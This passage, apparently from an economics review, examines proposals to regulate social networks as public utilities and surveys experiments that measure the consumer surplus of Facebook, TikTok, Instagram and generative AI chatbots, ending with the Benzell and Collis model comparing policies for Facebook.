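| Democratic governance | Letting panels of citizens help decide how the algorithms work | None directly |

Simons and Ghosh's main example of discrimination is a model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. If women have tended in the past to click on advertisements for lower-paid jobs, the model will show women more of those. A nondiscrimination rule would stop this. Women who then found better-paid work would gain, perhaps a great deal, while the company would sell fewer clicks and some users would see advertisements that interested them less. Simons and Ghosh accept some loss of static efficiency because they value fairness more, and they quote Senator Mark Warner's view that "a degree of computational inefficiency"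 is acceptable for the sake of fairness.

The most recent proposal of this kind, *Governing Social Media as a Public Utility* (Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello, 2026), is also mainly about public debate. It calls for governments to set up public social networks alongside the private ones, mainly to reduce misinformation. Courts would decide which posts were illegal, and users' votes would help rank the rest. The model is German public broadcasting, where unions, religious organizations and other groups choose members of the governing boards. Fees, donations, advertising and premium services would pay for the networks, possibly with help from taxes.

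Users would gain from a good public network with few advertisements, but like any new network, it would start with no users. Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello prefer several competing networks because a government could take over a single one more easily. Weyl and White warn against this fragmentation, and Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello concede that public networks in different countries would lose some of their value unless connected.

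### Whether the leader would lose its place anyway

Thierer argued that social media has no physical bottleneck. A competitor to the local water utility must dig up the streets, while a competitor to Facebook needs "code, computers, and servers". He also thought the market leaders changed too quickly to be worth regulating. In February 2007 a Guardian columnist asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. News Corporation had bought MySpace for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for $35 million in 2011.

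Thierer's greatest fear was that calling Facebook a utility would make it a permanent monopoly. A commission responsible for a service tends to protect the company that provides it. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years and never allowed a new major airline to join the sixteen operating in 1938.

Later events weakened part of Thierer's argument. He described Google+ as a "very formidable threat" to Facebook, which later bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. He was right that servers are easy to get, but he also wrote that the real difficulty was building a user base, and a lack of users can keep a rival out as effectively as a lack of physical infrastructure. On the other hand, TikTok later took a large share of users' time, which became a central issue in the government's monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's parent company.

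The airline example is good evidence against limits on entry, but a duty to connect makes entry easier, as it did for MCI, whose customers could then reach everyone on AT&T's local lines. Thierer's criticism applies most to Weyl and White's proposal, because they would deliberately help one company to win. They acknowledge that such a company might become powerful enough to control its regulator.

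*Regulating Multisided Platforms?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2020) explains how a newcomer could overtake a larger network. Suppose the leader has half of potential users and a newcomer has signed up a different 20%. If joining is cheap, half of the leader's users might join the newcomer while keeping their old accounts. The newcomer then reaches 45% of potential users and looks almost as attractive as the leader to people who have joined neither. The leader can't prevent this by cutting its price, because its users have already joined and are only deciding whether to add a second service.

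Social networks differ from most utilities in an important way: people can belong to several networks at once, while households usually buy electricity from one company. But Tirole notes that people who belong to several platforms may still depend on one of them for a particular use, and advertisers who want to reach them then still have to deal with that platform.

Abrantes-Metz and Metz also question whether one network is always best. Three telephone subscribers can form three pairs, four can form six, and five can form ten, so the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A dating service doesn't benefit from growth in the same way, because its users don't have time to meet twice as many people. A regulator would have to work out which kind of network it was dealing with, then decide how many networks there should be and what they could charge.

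They accept that price control might help today's users but object that it could prevent better services later. They contrast platforms with utilities, where "electrons are electrons". The contrast is overdrawn, because telephone service was a utility and did improve. But regulation delayed some of those improvements, so the worry is reasonable. It applies mainly to rules that reduce the reward for a new product or make a company wait for permission to launch it.

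### What a regulator would cap

A free service has no fee to cap, as Kury observed, but a regulator could limit other things. In the worked example, each user of the free service brings in 120 from advertisers, and 70 people join despite the annoying advertisements.

Halving the advertisements raises consumer surplus by nearly half if the service stays free. But if the advertising income from each user also falls by half, to 60, the company does better by charging a fee of 22.50. Only about 62 people then stay, and users as a group are worse off than before the rule.

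| Rule | Fee | Users | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 70 | 2,450 | 5,800 |
| Half the advertisements, company sets the fee | 22.50 | 62.5 | 1,953 | 2,706 |
| Half the advertisements, fee held at zero | 0 | 85 | 3,613 | 2,200 |

Thierer predicted this response in 2013, warning that rules on advertising or data collection could lead free services to start charging. The example is consistent with his prediction, but a regulator could limit the fee as well. With both limits, users gain about 1,160 and the company still makes a profit. However, its profit falls by 3,600, about three times what users gain, so total value drops even before counting what advertisers lose. A regulator would adopt both limits if it cared only about consumer surplus, but not if it cared about static efficiency.

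The result depends on the advertising market. If scarcer advertisements became more valuable, and the income from each user fell only to 90, the company would charge just 7.50. Users would then gain about 550 even without a limit on the fee, though advertisers would pay 50% more for each advertisement.

Limits on data collection work in a similar way. They help people who dislike being tracked, but they make each user less valuable to advertisers, so the company may add advertisements or charge a fee. Someone who doesn't mind being tracked could end up worse off.

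A cap on advertising prices would probably mean more advertisements for users, but it might also lower the prices they pay for advertised products. Tirole points out that advertising spending raises advertisers' costs and may therefore raise the prices of their products.

Tirole adds that even a price of zero may be too high, since a user's data and attention could be worth more than the service costs to provide. Abrantes-Metz and Metz argue in a footnote that the ideal price may be below cost because each new member of a network benefits the others. If either argument holds, a regulator who applied the usual utility formula, which sets the price to cover average cost, would set it too high.

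### Measuring a platform's costs

A regulator could cap the company's total profit instead of individual prices and let the company decide how to share the reduction between users and advertisers. Tirole, who won the Nobel Prize in economics partly for his work on regulation, thinks this would be nearly impossible. Telephone regulators could add up what a company had invested because they had monitored its spending every year. No regulator kept such accounts for Facebook when it was one of many start-ups that might have failed, and the profits of the one that succeeded have to make up for the losses on the others.

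In a talk published by Columbia Business School as *Why Google and Facebook Can't Be Broken Up Like a Utility* (2018), Tirole guessed that one in ten or one in twenty such companies succeeds. Suppose each start-up costs $1 billion and investors require an average return of 8%, or $80 million a year per start-up. The winner then has to earn $800 million a year if one in ten succeeds, or $1.6 billion if one in twenty does. A commission that looked only at what the winner had spent would allow it $80 million, and investors who expected this would not have funded any of the start-ups.

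Regulating a social network as a utility is also difficult because it uses the same software and engineers to serve the whole world, whereas a local telephone company's wires are where its customers live. If American and European regulators each let the company recover 60% of its shared costs from their own users, it would recover 120% of those costs. If each allowed 30%, it would recover only 60%. Companies can also move patents and data to whichever country suits them, as they already do to reduce their taxes.

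These are strong objections to setting an exact rate of return, but they do not prove that the largest platforms earn no more than they need to. Tirole considers that an open question and thinks governments have reasons to intervene either way, for instance when a company buys a start-up to avoid competing with it. He is more sympathetic to a specialized agency that sets rules of conduct for the largest companies and perhaps monitors what they charge other businesses, but does not regulate final prices.

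McNish partly answers the measurement problem by proposing to regulate an asset instead of a company. In Facebook's case, the asset might be the database of what people have posted. The government would put the database into a separate utility, which would charge for access based on its costs. Competing apps would use the database to offer different feeds with fewer advertisements or better moderation. To qualify for regulation, an asset would have to be a natural monopoly with a uniform product, be separable from the rest of the business, have been a monopoly for some time, and matter enough to the public to justify the risks of regulation.

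A commission could track the costs of a new database utility from its first day, but someone would still have to value the database when the utility took it over. Counting only the servers would leave out most of what Facebook spent to attract the people who wrote the posts. Using the profit Facebook earns from the database would build the monopoly price into the utility's costs, so users would gain very little. Tirole also warns that technology may change before the separation is finished, and that data lose some of their value when a company can no longer combine them with other data.

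American courts can sometimes order a company to give competitors access without public utility regulation. In September 2025, a federal judge in an antitrust case ordered Google to share some of its search index data with competitors, a remedy McNish considers similar in spirit to his own proposal.

### From pipelines to posts

Kury suggests on Inforrm that regulators set safety and fairness standards for social networks and fine those that break them, without regulating prices or profits. He compares the networks to pipelines and the electricity grid, which carry something that belongs to other people.

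He admits that fines are often too small. Under a 2005 law, the federal energy regulator's enforcement office can charge at most $1 million a day. In 2022 it settled eight investigations for $55.5 million in total. By comparison, the California power crisis of 2000–2001, which market manipulation helped to cause, cost customers an estimated $40 billion. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of the $55.8 billion in annual revenue that Simons and Ghosh reported for Facebook.

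Fair treatment is also harder to define on a social network. A pipeline company delivers the same gas to everyone, and supplying one customer doesn't interfere with supplying another. According to Simons and Ghosh, a typical Facebook user has thousands of posts waiting at any moment and will see only a few of them. Showing one person's post means leaving out someone else's, so the company cannot treat all posts alike. Private messages are much more like telephone calls, because the sender has already chosen who will receive them.

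In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that applied nondiscrimination rules to social media posts. Florida prohibited large platforms from banning candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate in a statewide race. It also restricted how they could moderate posts by news organizations. Texas prohibited platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of the opinions in them. The Texas legislature declared in the law that such platforms were common carriers.

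Neither law limited advertising, data collection or prices, and the legislators who passed them were mainly concerned with speech. People whose posts the platforms would have removed stood to gain an audience. Other users might have gained from a wider range of opinions, or lost if their feeds filled with things they did not want to see. The laws could therefore have raised or lowered consumer surplus.

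NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large internet companies, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, while another upheld Texas's. After the Supreme Court heard arguments in 2024, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner set out the historical objections to the states' position in *Social Media Companies Aren’t Common Carriers*. They wrote that a common carrier publishes a price and offers everyone the same service at that price, while social networks charge users nothing and show each of them something different. They added that the real customers are advertisers, and that a state cannot regulate a worldwide service without in effect regulating it for everyone.

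Some of these arguments are unconvincing. Facebook offers everyone the same price, even though that price is zero. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner also argue that platforms are unlike common carriers because governments don't regulate them in detail, but the debate is about whether governments should. Their point about different feeds is better, because a social network chooses most of what its users see, while a telephone company connects whatever calls its customers make.

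In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court rulings. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not done enough analysis to rule on either law as a whole. To defeat an entire law under the First Amendment, NetChoice had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The lower courts had concentrated on services such as Facebook's main feed and had hardly considered others that the laws might cover, such as direct messages.

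Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave the lower courts guidance about feeds. Kagan wrote that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts is engaged in expression, much as a newspaper editor is, and that a state may not override the company's choices to produce what the state considers a better balance of opinion. The majority left open the case of a feed that responds only to what each user does online. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, considered this part of the opinion nonbinding, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the common-carrier argument still deserved attention. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which have to examine how the laws apply to each service.

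The ruling makes it hard for a state to impose common carriage on a feed like Facebook's. The Court did not consider economic rules such as a limit on the number of advertisements or a duty to connect one company's messaging service to another's.

Ohio's case against Google is closer to traditional utility regulation. In June 2021 the state asked a county court to declare Google Search a common carrier, which would bar Google from favoring its own products in search results. Ohio complained, for example, that Google placed its own flight listings above those of other travel companies. The state did not ask for damages or control over prices. In May 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the common-carrier claim, which allowed the state to try to prove it. Equal treatment would help people looking for flights if Google's placement hides better offers, as Ohio claims, but it would make the service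 worse if most of them prefer to see Google's listings first.

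## Experiments on what social media and chatbots are worth to users

Economists measure the consumer surplus from a free service by finding the smallest payment a user would accept to give it up for a stated time. They call this amount willingness to accept. By this measure, social media is worth a great deal to its users, but some of the same experiments suggest that many people would be better off using it less or not at all.

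### From answers to a demand curve

In a typical choice experiment, researchers offer each person a single, randomly chosen amount to give up a service for a month, and the person accepts or refuses. The researchers then pick some of those who accepted, make them the same offer for real, and pay them if they stay off the service. Someone who would need at least $40 does best by answering honestly, since refusing $50 could mean missing a payment they would want, and accepting $30 could mean giving up the service for too little.

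Suppose 400 people take part, 100 at each of four amounts. The researchers assume that everyone would refuse to leave for nothing and that nobody would refuse $100.

| Offer for one month | Share who refuse | Added to average value since the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% (assumed) | |
| $20 | 80% | $18 |
| $40 | 60% | $14 |
| $60 | 30% | $9 |
| $80 | 10% | $4 |
| $100 | 0% (assumed) | $1 |

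The shares in the middle column form a demand curve. The area under it is the average value of the service, because a person who values the service at $50 refuses every offer below $50 and so adds $50 to the total. Between $20 and $40, an average of 70% refuse, so that range adds $14 (70% of $20). The total area is $46 per person, and the median person values the service at about $47.

The top of the curve is a guess, and the average depends heavily on it. If the last refusals came at $1,000 instead of $100, the average would rise to $91 but the median would not change. Researchers often report the median for this reason, but a regulator interested in total surplus needs the average.

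People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The amounts in these experiments are therefore probably higher than what users would pay if Facebook started charging.

### What people wanted for leaving Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) applied the method to several popular services in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*. The median user needed about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Two other teams, reporting together in *How much is social media worth?*, ran auctions in which each participant named a price for leaving Facebook. In this type of auction, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, so bidders gain nothing by overstating their price.

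Estimates vary with who takes part. Later American studies found median values for Facebook of $49, $64 and $100 a month. The highest comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), which recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and so probably attracted keener users than average. A regulator who relied on that study would put Facebook's value to the typical user at twice the 2019 figure.

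Allcott and Braghieri's team also studied what happened to people who left Facebook. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they recruited 2,743 users and asked how much they would have to be paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers randomly chose some of this group, paid them $102 each to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of the group.

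Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall and more time seeing family and friends and watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarized. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

After the experiment, these people used Facebook less than the comparison group and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. One possible reason is that people find it hard to predict life without a service they use every day. The well-being result doesn't cover the 39% who wanted more than $102, because they were never asked to leave. They may have had good reasons for wanting more.

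This makes the number of users and the hours they spend poor measures of success for a regulator. But people lost something when they left, so it doesn't follow that the regulator should try to reduce use. Part of what they lost was knowledge of the news, which matters to other voters and isn't counted in anyone's consumer surplus.

### Use that people would rather avoid

Many people say they spend more time on their phones than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure how much of that time reflects a lack of self-control. In 2020 they had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

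Researchers paid members of one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.

Another group received no payment but could set daily time limits, which the app enforced from the following day. In this group, 89% set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

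The researchers combined these results in a model and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use social media an average of 48 minutes less a day, a 31% reduction. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

In a 2026 policy brief of the same name, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. But they cite estimates that a single platform produces between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. If these figures are roughly right, people can use a service far more than they would like and still be much better off than without it.

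These results support helping people use less if they want to, rather than limiting everyone's use. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. A regulator could require platforms to prompt users to set time limits, much as telephone regulators set quality standards. The design of these limits would matter, because users can immediately override the ones built into most phones. In some versions of the experiment, people had to wait between two and twenty minutes before extending a limit, which gave the temptation time to pass. The researchers also walked participants through setting their limits, and they expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

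A regulator could instead prohibit features that weaken self-control, such as endlessly scrolling feeds. American courts have begun to consider this. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Harmful features are hard to identify because good features also make people stay longer. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose the feature if they decided in advance, but they say that telling the two kinds apart needs more research.

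The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the 31% may be out of date. It also included no one under 18, the group that most concerns legislators.

### When everyone else is there

The experiments so far asked people to leave a platform while others stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would want if everyone around them left TikTok or Instagram too. As in other choice experiments, the students' answers could affect what they were later paid.

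They asked student users of each platform about three situations, each lasting four weeks. In the first, only the student would leave the platform. In the second, the other participants at the university would also be asked to leave, and some presumably would. In the third, all the participants would leave together.

| Average value to current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
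| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving when some others have left | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave the platform. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users valued the platform negatively in this sense. Students who didn't use the platforms wanted everyone to leave even more strongly. With these non-users included, the average student would pay $43 for everyone to leave TikTok for four weeks and $9 for everyone to leave Instagram.

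The $55 and the −$24 don't contradict each other because they compare TikTok with different things. The question about leaving alone compares using TikTok with being one of the few people on campus who don't. The question about leaving together compares using it with a campus where nobody does. If both answers are accurate, then

cost of being left out = 55 − (−24) = $79

for the average TikTok user. TikTok leaves this student $24 worse off than if nobody had it, but quitting alone would cost another $55, so the student stays. The usual measure counts the $55 as consumer surplus even though part of what the student is paying for is protection from a harm that TikTok's popularity created.

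Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call a product a trap when people feel pressure to use it but would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who preferred that the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. As a check, they also asked about a maps app, which people use without caring much who else does, and only 5% would have preferred a world without it.

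The number of users who are trapped is less certain. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with the 60% whose answers about money implied it. For Instagram, the direct question gave 57% and the answers about money gave 46%. Students may also like four weeks off more than they would like a permanent ban, and they are more exposed to one another's social lives than most adults are. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that encourages groups to take time off social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

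Even with these doubts, the finding undermines one of the main arguments for regulating a network like a utility. Telephone regulators wanted every home connected partly because each new subscriber made the telephone more useful to the rest. Weyl and White's proposal to subsidize platform use relies on the same idea. The effect also appeared among the students, who valued TikTok $16 less when some of their friends had left. But each new user also makes life worse for those who stay away, and on these campuses that harm was larger. A rule that brought in more users could therefore raise measured surplus while making students worse off.

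Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that a tax heavy enough to end all use would have made the students in their study better off on average. They don't recommend one, because many students benefited from the platforms and a smaller tax would hurt those who kept using them. They prefer rules against features that punish people for staying away. For example, TikTok hides comments on its videos from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them.

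Interoperability could have some of the same effect by making it easier to quit a large network, because someone who quit could still see an invitation or answer a message. How much this would help depends on whether students fear missing information or being the only ones who aren't on the network, since connecting the networks solves only the first problem.

### What advertisements cost users

Limits on advertising are the closest equivalent to a price cap on a free service, and they help users only as much as the ads bother them. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 study that used this group to test whether people value Facebook more without ads.

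Researchers offered 53,083 Facebook users in thirteen countries random amounts between $5 and $100 to leave the site for a month. The median user who saw no advertisements would leave for $31.95, and the median user who saw them would leave for $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with advertisements lowering Facebook's monthly value to users by as much as $3 or raising it by as much as $1.25. Advertisements might raise the value because they help some people find products they like.

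In the earlier example of a free social network, advertisements annoyed each user as much as a fee of 30 would, and halving them raised consumer surplus by nearly half. If they annoyed users only as much as a fee of 5, halving them would raise surplus by about 5%. Facebook earned an average of $3.18 per user per month worldwide at the time, and $16.10 in the United States and Canada. A ban on advertisements would probably have cost the company more per user than the typical user would have gained.

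People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who did not, but the two groups valued Facebook almost equally. A regulator who measured value by time spent would conclude that removing advertisements clearly benefited users. Given what Allcott's team found about self-control, users may have preferred not to spend some of the extra time they spent without advertisements.

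One reason for caution is that five of the study's seven authors worked at Meta during the research, and four still did when the paper came out. Response was also low. Among users who were shown advertisements, only about 1 in 40 of those who saw the invitation completed the survey. The researchers emailed real offers to 381 people who had said they would accept, but only 170 accepted and 113 stayed away for the month. Some may never have seen the email, but others may have understated how much they would need to be paid. Such understatement affects the $31 figure more than the comparison between the two groups, unless one group was more prone to it.

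The experiment also removed advertisements for one person at a time. If Facebook removed them for everyone, it would have to find other income, and the prices of advertised products might change. The researchers did not vary how much personal data Facebook used to choose the advertisements, so their result provides little evidence about privacy rules.

### What chatbots are worth

Some of the same economists have applied the method to generative AI. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from these tools in 2024. The companies selling them took in about $7 billion in US revenue.

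Collis has published the demand curve behind this estimate. At an offer of $3 a month, 50.6% of users would keep their AI tools. The share falls to 28.4% at $55, 27.5% at $150 and 12.2% at $400. Joining all the published points with straight lines gives an average of about $98 a month, the figure Collis uses. Multiplying that by 82.3 million users and twelve months gives $97 billion.

Half of that average comes from the range between $150 and $400. Most of the surplus therefore goes to a minority of people who value the tools very highly, while about half of users would give them up for a few dollars.

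In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026.

| Year of estimate | Average value per user per month | American users (millions) | Consumer surplus per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 | 97 |
| 2025 | $98 | 99 | 116 |
| 2026 (March) | $124.50 | 115 | 172 |

The median valuation rose from $3.39 in 2025 to $11.48 in March 2026, so typical users valued the tools more than before, but still much less than Facebook. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the $172 billion figure. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* raises it to $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown again since March, but the average user's valuation had fallen slightly.

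These estimates are weaker than the ones for Facebook because the offers to pay people to give up a chatbot were hypothetical, and people may answer carelessly when no money is at stake. On the other hand, the researchers counted no valuation above $500 a month, although 12% of users in March 2026 refused that amount. Both problems affect the level of the estimates more than the trend, since the researchers asked the same question each time.

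The question also covered all AI tools at once. A person who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude, so the surplus from any one company's product must be much smaller than its share of the $172 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users of different chatbots did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and that people who used several chatbots did not value AI more than people who used one. They think this may mean the tools are close substitutes for the average user.

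For now, a price cap on chatbots could do little for consumers. Three quarters of the users surveyed in March 2026 had no paid subscription. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025, and a cap could save Americans only part of their share of that. By contrast, the $172 billion estimate implies that Americans would lose about $14.4 billion in value if they had no chatbots for a month. Hausman made a similar point about voice mail, where consumers lost far more from the delay than they would have from the overcharging the FCC wanted to prevent. But a rule that delayed one company's model would do much less harm if the others stayed available, and a price cap could save consumers more if companies raised their prices once people had come to depend on chatbots.

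### Whether chatbots could be a trap

The surveys on generative AI asked each person about giving it up alone. When students were asked that question about TikTok, even those who wished it would disappear appeared to value it, so the $172 billion estimate could similarly include value reported by people who wish generative AI would disappear.

The cause would have to be different for chatbots, because most people do not use them to keep up with friends. They might use them to keep up with competitors. Suppose a university grades on a curve, and a chatbot saves each student time worth $15 a month. A student who stopped using it alone would lose the $15 and fall in the ranking, which the student would pay $40 to avoid. Each student would ask for $55 to do so. If they all stopped together, the ranking would stay the same and each would lose only $15.

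In this example, the usual measure overstates the chatbot's value almost fourfold, but the students are still better off having it. It becomes a trap only if using it also does them more than $15 worth of harm, perhaps because they learn less. Rivalry alone is therefore not enough to reproduce the TikTok result.

Students are a natural group to study for such an effect. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), a survey of undergraduates at a large American public university, 63% said they used chatbots daily or weekly. Workers may feel similar pressure. Nearly half the people in the March 2026 survey used generative AI for their jobs, and they valued it more than otherwise similar people who did not. This may be because it helps them get more done or because they fear falling behind colleagues who use it, but it is impossible to tell which from their answers.

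Most chatbot use looks less competitive than this. About 84% of those surveyed used chatbots to look things up and 55% for practical guidance, which makes them more like the maps app than like Instagram. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't harm a neighbor who uses a cookbook. Self-control may be a more relevant concern for people who use chatbots for company or conversation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimates leave out any harm from addiction or loss of skills.

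Researchers could test for a trap by asking everyone in a class or office how much they would want to be paid, or would pay, to give up chatbots together. The answer would affect the case for a duty to serve everyone. If chatbots mainly save people time, serving more people adds to the total benefit, but if they mainly help people get ahead of one another, much of what each new user gains is someone else's loss.

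## A model of Facebook and the policies tested on it

Benzell and Collis (2022), in *Regulating Digital Platform Monopolies*, built a model of how Facebook and its users would react to regulation and used it to compare seven policies. The experiments on leaving Facebook measure what it is worth to people as it now operates, so they can't show what would happen if a government taxed it, split it up or made it connect to rivals. Facebook would probably change how much advertising it showed, some people would join or leave, and some of their friends would follow.

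### How the model works

The model sorts American adults into twelve groups, by sex and by six age brackets. People use Facebook if they value it more than whatever else they would do with the time. Its value to each of them is

value of friends on Facebook − a × advertising revenue per user

where a is the annoyance, in dollars, that comes with each dollar of advertising revenue. The groups differ in how much they dislike advertising, how easily they would give up Facebook, and how much they value friends from each of the other groups. Facebook chooses how much to advertise. In the simulations it raises or lowers advertising for everyone at once, because Benzell and Collis had no evidence on whether it showed some groups more than others.

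More advertising drives some people away, which makes Facebook less useful to their friends, so more people leave. If there were only one group, the final effect would be

long-run change in users = direct change ÷ (1 − b)

where b measures how strongly people's use depends on other people's use. Suppose b is 0.5 and extra advertising directly drives away 2 million users. Another 1 million leave because those 2 million have gone, then 500,000, then 250,000, and so on. The total approaches 4 million, which is 2 million divided by 0.5. If b were 0.9, the total would be 20 million. If b were 1 or more, each round of departures would be at least as large as the one before, and the network would empty. With twelve groups, b becomes a 12-by-12 table of how much each group depends on every other, but the principle is the same.

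A cut in advertising works the same way in reverse. Even a monopolist therefore has some reason to show fewer ads to people whose presence attracts others. If it could set advertising separately for each group, it would show the most ads to people who would stay anyway and whose friends would hardly miss them.

### The surveys

In the summer of 2019, Benzell and Collis collected 57,195 responses through Google Surveys, which puts single questions to people who want to read a paid article or earn a small reward. They asked some respondents whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for $5, $10, $15 or $20. Others said whether they would drop all their Facebook friends of a certain age and sex for a month, or how much they would pay to see no advertisements. All these offers were hypothetical. The rest of the respondents described how many friends they had and what kinds.

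The answers about friends look plausible. Women over 65 put the highest value on friends who were men aged 18 to 24, perhaps because many of these were grandsons and nephews. The most valuable kinds of friendship were worth more than 50 cents a month each, but most were worth far less. The average user's dislike of advertisements was equivalent to losing about 20 cents for each dollar the advertisements brought in, or about $2.30 a month. Facebook's own experiment on advertisements is consistent with that figure, but also with zero.

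| Baseline, United States, 2019 | Total | Per user |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 154.1 million | |
| Consumer surplus per month | $12.2 billion | $79 |
| Advertising revenue per month | $1.79 billion | $11.62 |

Users therefore gained almost seven times as much as Facebook earned from them. But the highest offer in the survey was $20, and Benzell and Collis estimated higher valuations by fitting a curve to the answers and extending it. Their published curves imply that roughly three quarters of the $12.2 billion surplus comes from the part above $20.

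Later work suggests that the total is not too high. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), Aral, Benzell, Collis and colleagues made offers of up to $200 in late 2023 and told participants that some would be real. They put Facebook's value at $101 per user per month, or $17.9 billion per month for the country.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy funded the 2022 study. Collis received money from Meta for other research after this work was substantially complete. The two economists had asked Facebook to run experiments that would improve their estimates. The company declined but released data on how friendships were distributed among the groups, and the economists compared these data with their survey answers.

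### Why Facebook does not show more advertisements

Benzell and Collis first asked how much advertising would bring in the most revenue, assuming that each extra dollar of ad revenue bothered users as much as a one-dollar fee would. In the model, the answer is about $53 a month per user, compared with the actual $11.62. About 32% of users would leave at once. Another 11% of the original users would follow because their friends had gone, and further rounds of departures would bring the total to 49%. (The one-group formula gives nearly the same total, since 11 divided by 32 puts b at about 0.35, and 32 divided by 0.65 is 49.) Facebook's revenue would still more than double, to $4.17 billion a month, while consumer surplus would fall by 42%.

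Benzell and Collis infer that Facebook advertised so little because it values having users for reasons besides the advertising revenue they bring in now. They call this extra value the shadow value of a user and set it at the level that makes Facebook's actual amount of advertising its best choice.

A rough calculation shows how large this value has to be. In the model, removing all $11.62 of advertising per user would bring in 5.2% more users, so each dollar keeps away about 0.45%, or 690,000 people. Facebook could earn another $154 million a month by adding a dollar of advertising per user. If it is right not to, each of the 690,000 people it would lose must be worth about $223 a month, of which advertising accounts for $12. Working backward from the paper's full results gives a similar shadow value of about $207.

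That is eighteen times what Facebook earned per user from advertising. If every American user were worth that much, the total would be $383 billion a year, nearly seven times Facebook's worldwide revenue as reported by Simons and Ghosh. Benzell and Collis apply the value only to people who join or leave, but such a high figure is still hard to explain.

Benzell and Collis suggest several reasons why Facebook might want more users than advertising alone would justify. It might use their data to improve its products, or hope to sell them something later, such as virtual reality headsets. It might want a margin of safety in case some users' departures led others to leave. It might also be keeping advertising low to discourage new rivals or avoid regulation. Better products benefit society, but keeping out rivals probably doesn't. In their preferred results, they count the entire shadow value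 as a social benefit.

A simpler possibility is that the model overstates how much more Facebook could have earned. It assumes that advertisers would pay the same price per advertisement however many Facebook showed. If more space lowered the price, as it does in most markets, extra advertising would bring in less and Facebook would need less reason to limit it. The same is true if advertisements drive away more people than the surveys suggest. Because the shadow value is whatever remains unexplained, it includes any error of this kind.

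### What each policy would do

The table shows percentage changes from the 2019 baseline. Total welfare is the sum of consumer surplus, advertising revenue and any tax collected. The second-to-last column also includes the shadow value of users gained or lost.

| Policy | Facebook's advertising revenue after tax | Users | Consumer surplus | Total welfare, with shadow value | Total welfare, without it |
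|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on advertising revenue | −21.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Tax per user that raises the same amount | −1.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Advertising revenue paid back to users | −100.0 | +12.1 | +17.8 | +30.3 | +2.7 |
| Perfect competition with interoperability | −100.0 | +5.2 | +6.6 | +4.8 | −7.0 |
| Failed split into two monopolies | −49.5 | −21.8 | −33.0 | −84.7 | −35.1 |
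| Failed separation from Meta's other apps | −15.1 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −10.1 | −5.3 |
| State-owned Facebook run for social value | −381.7 | +16.5 | +23.9 | +9.6 | −27.9 |

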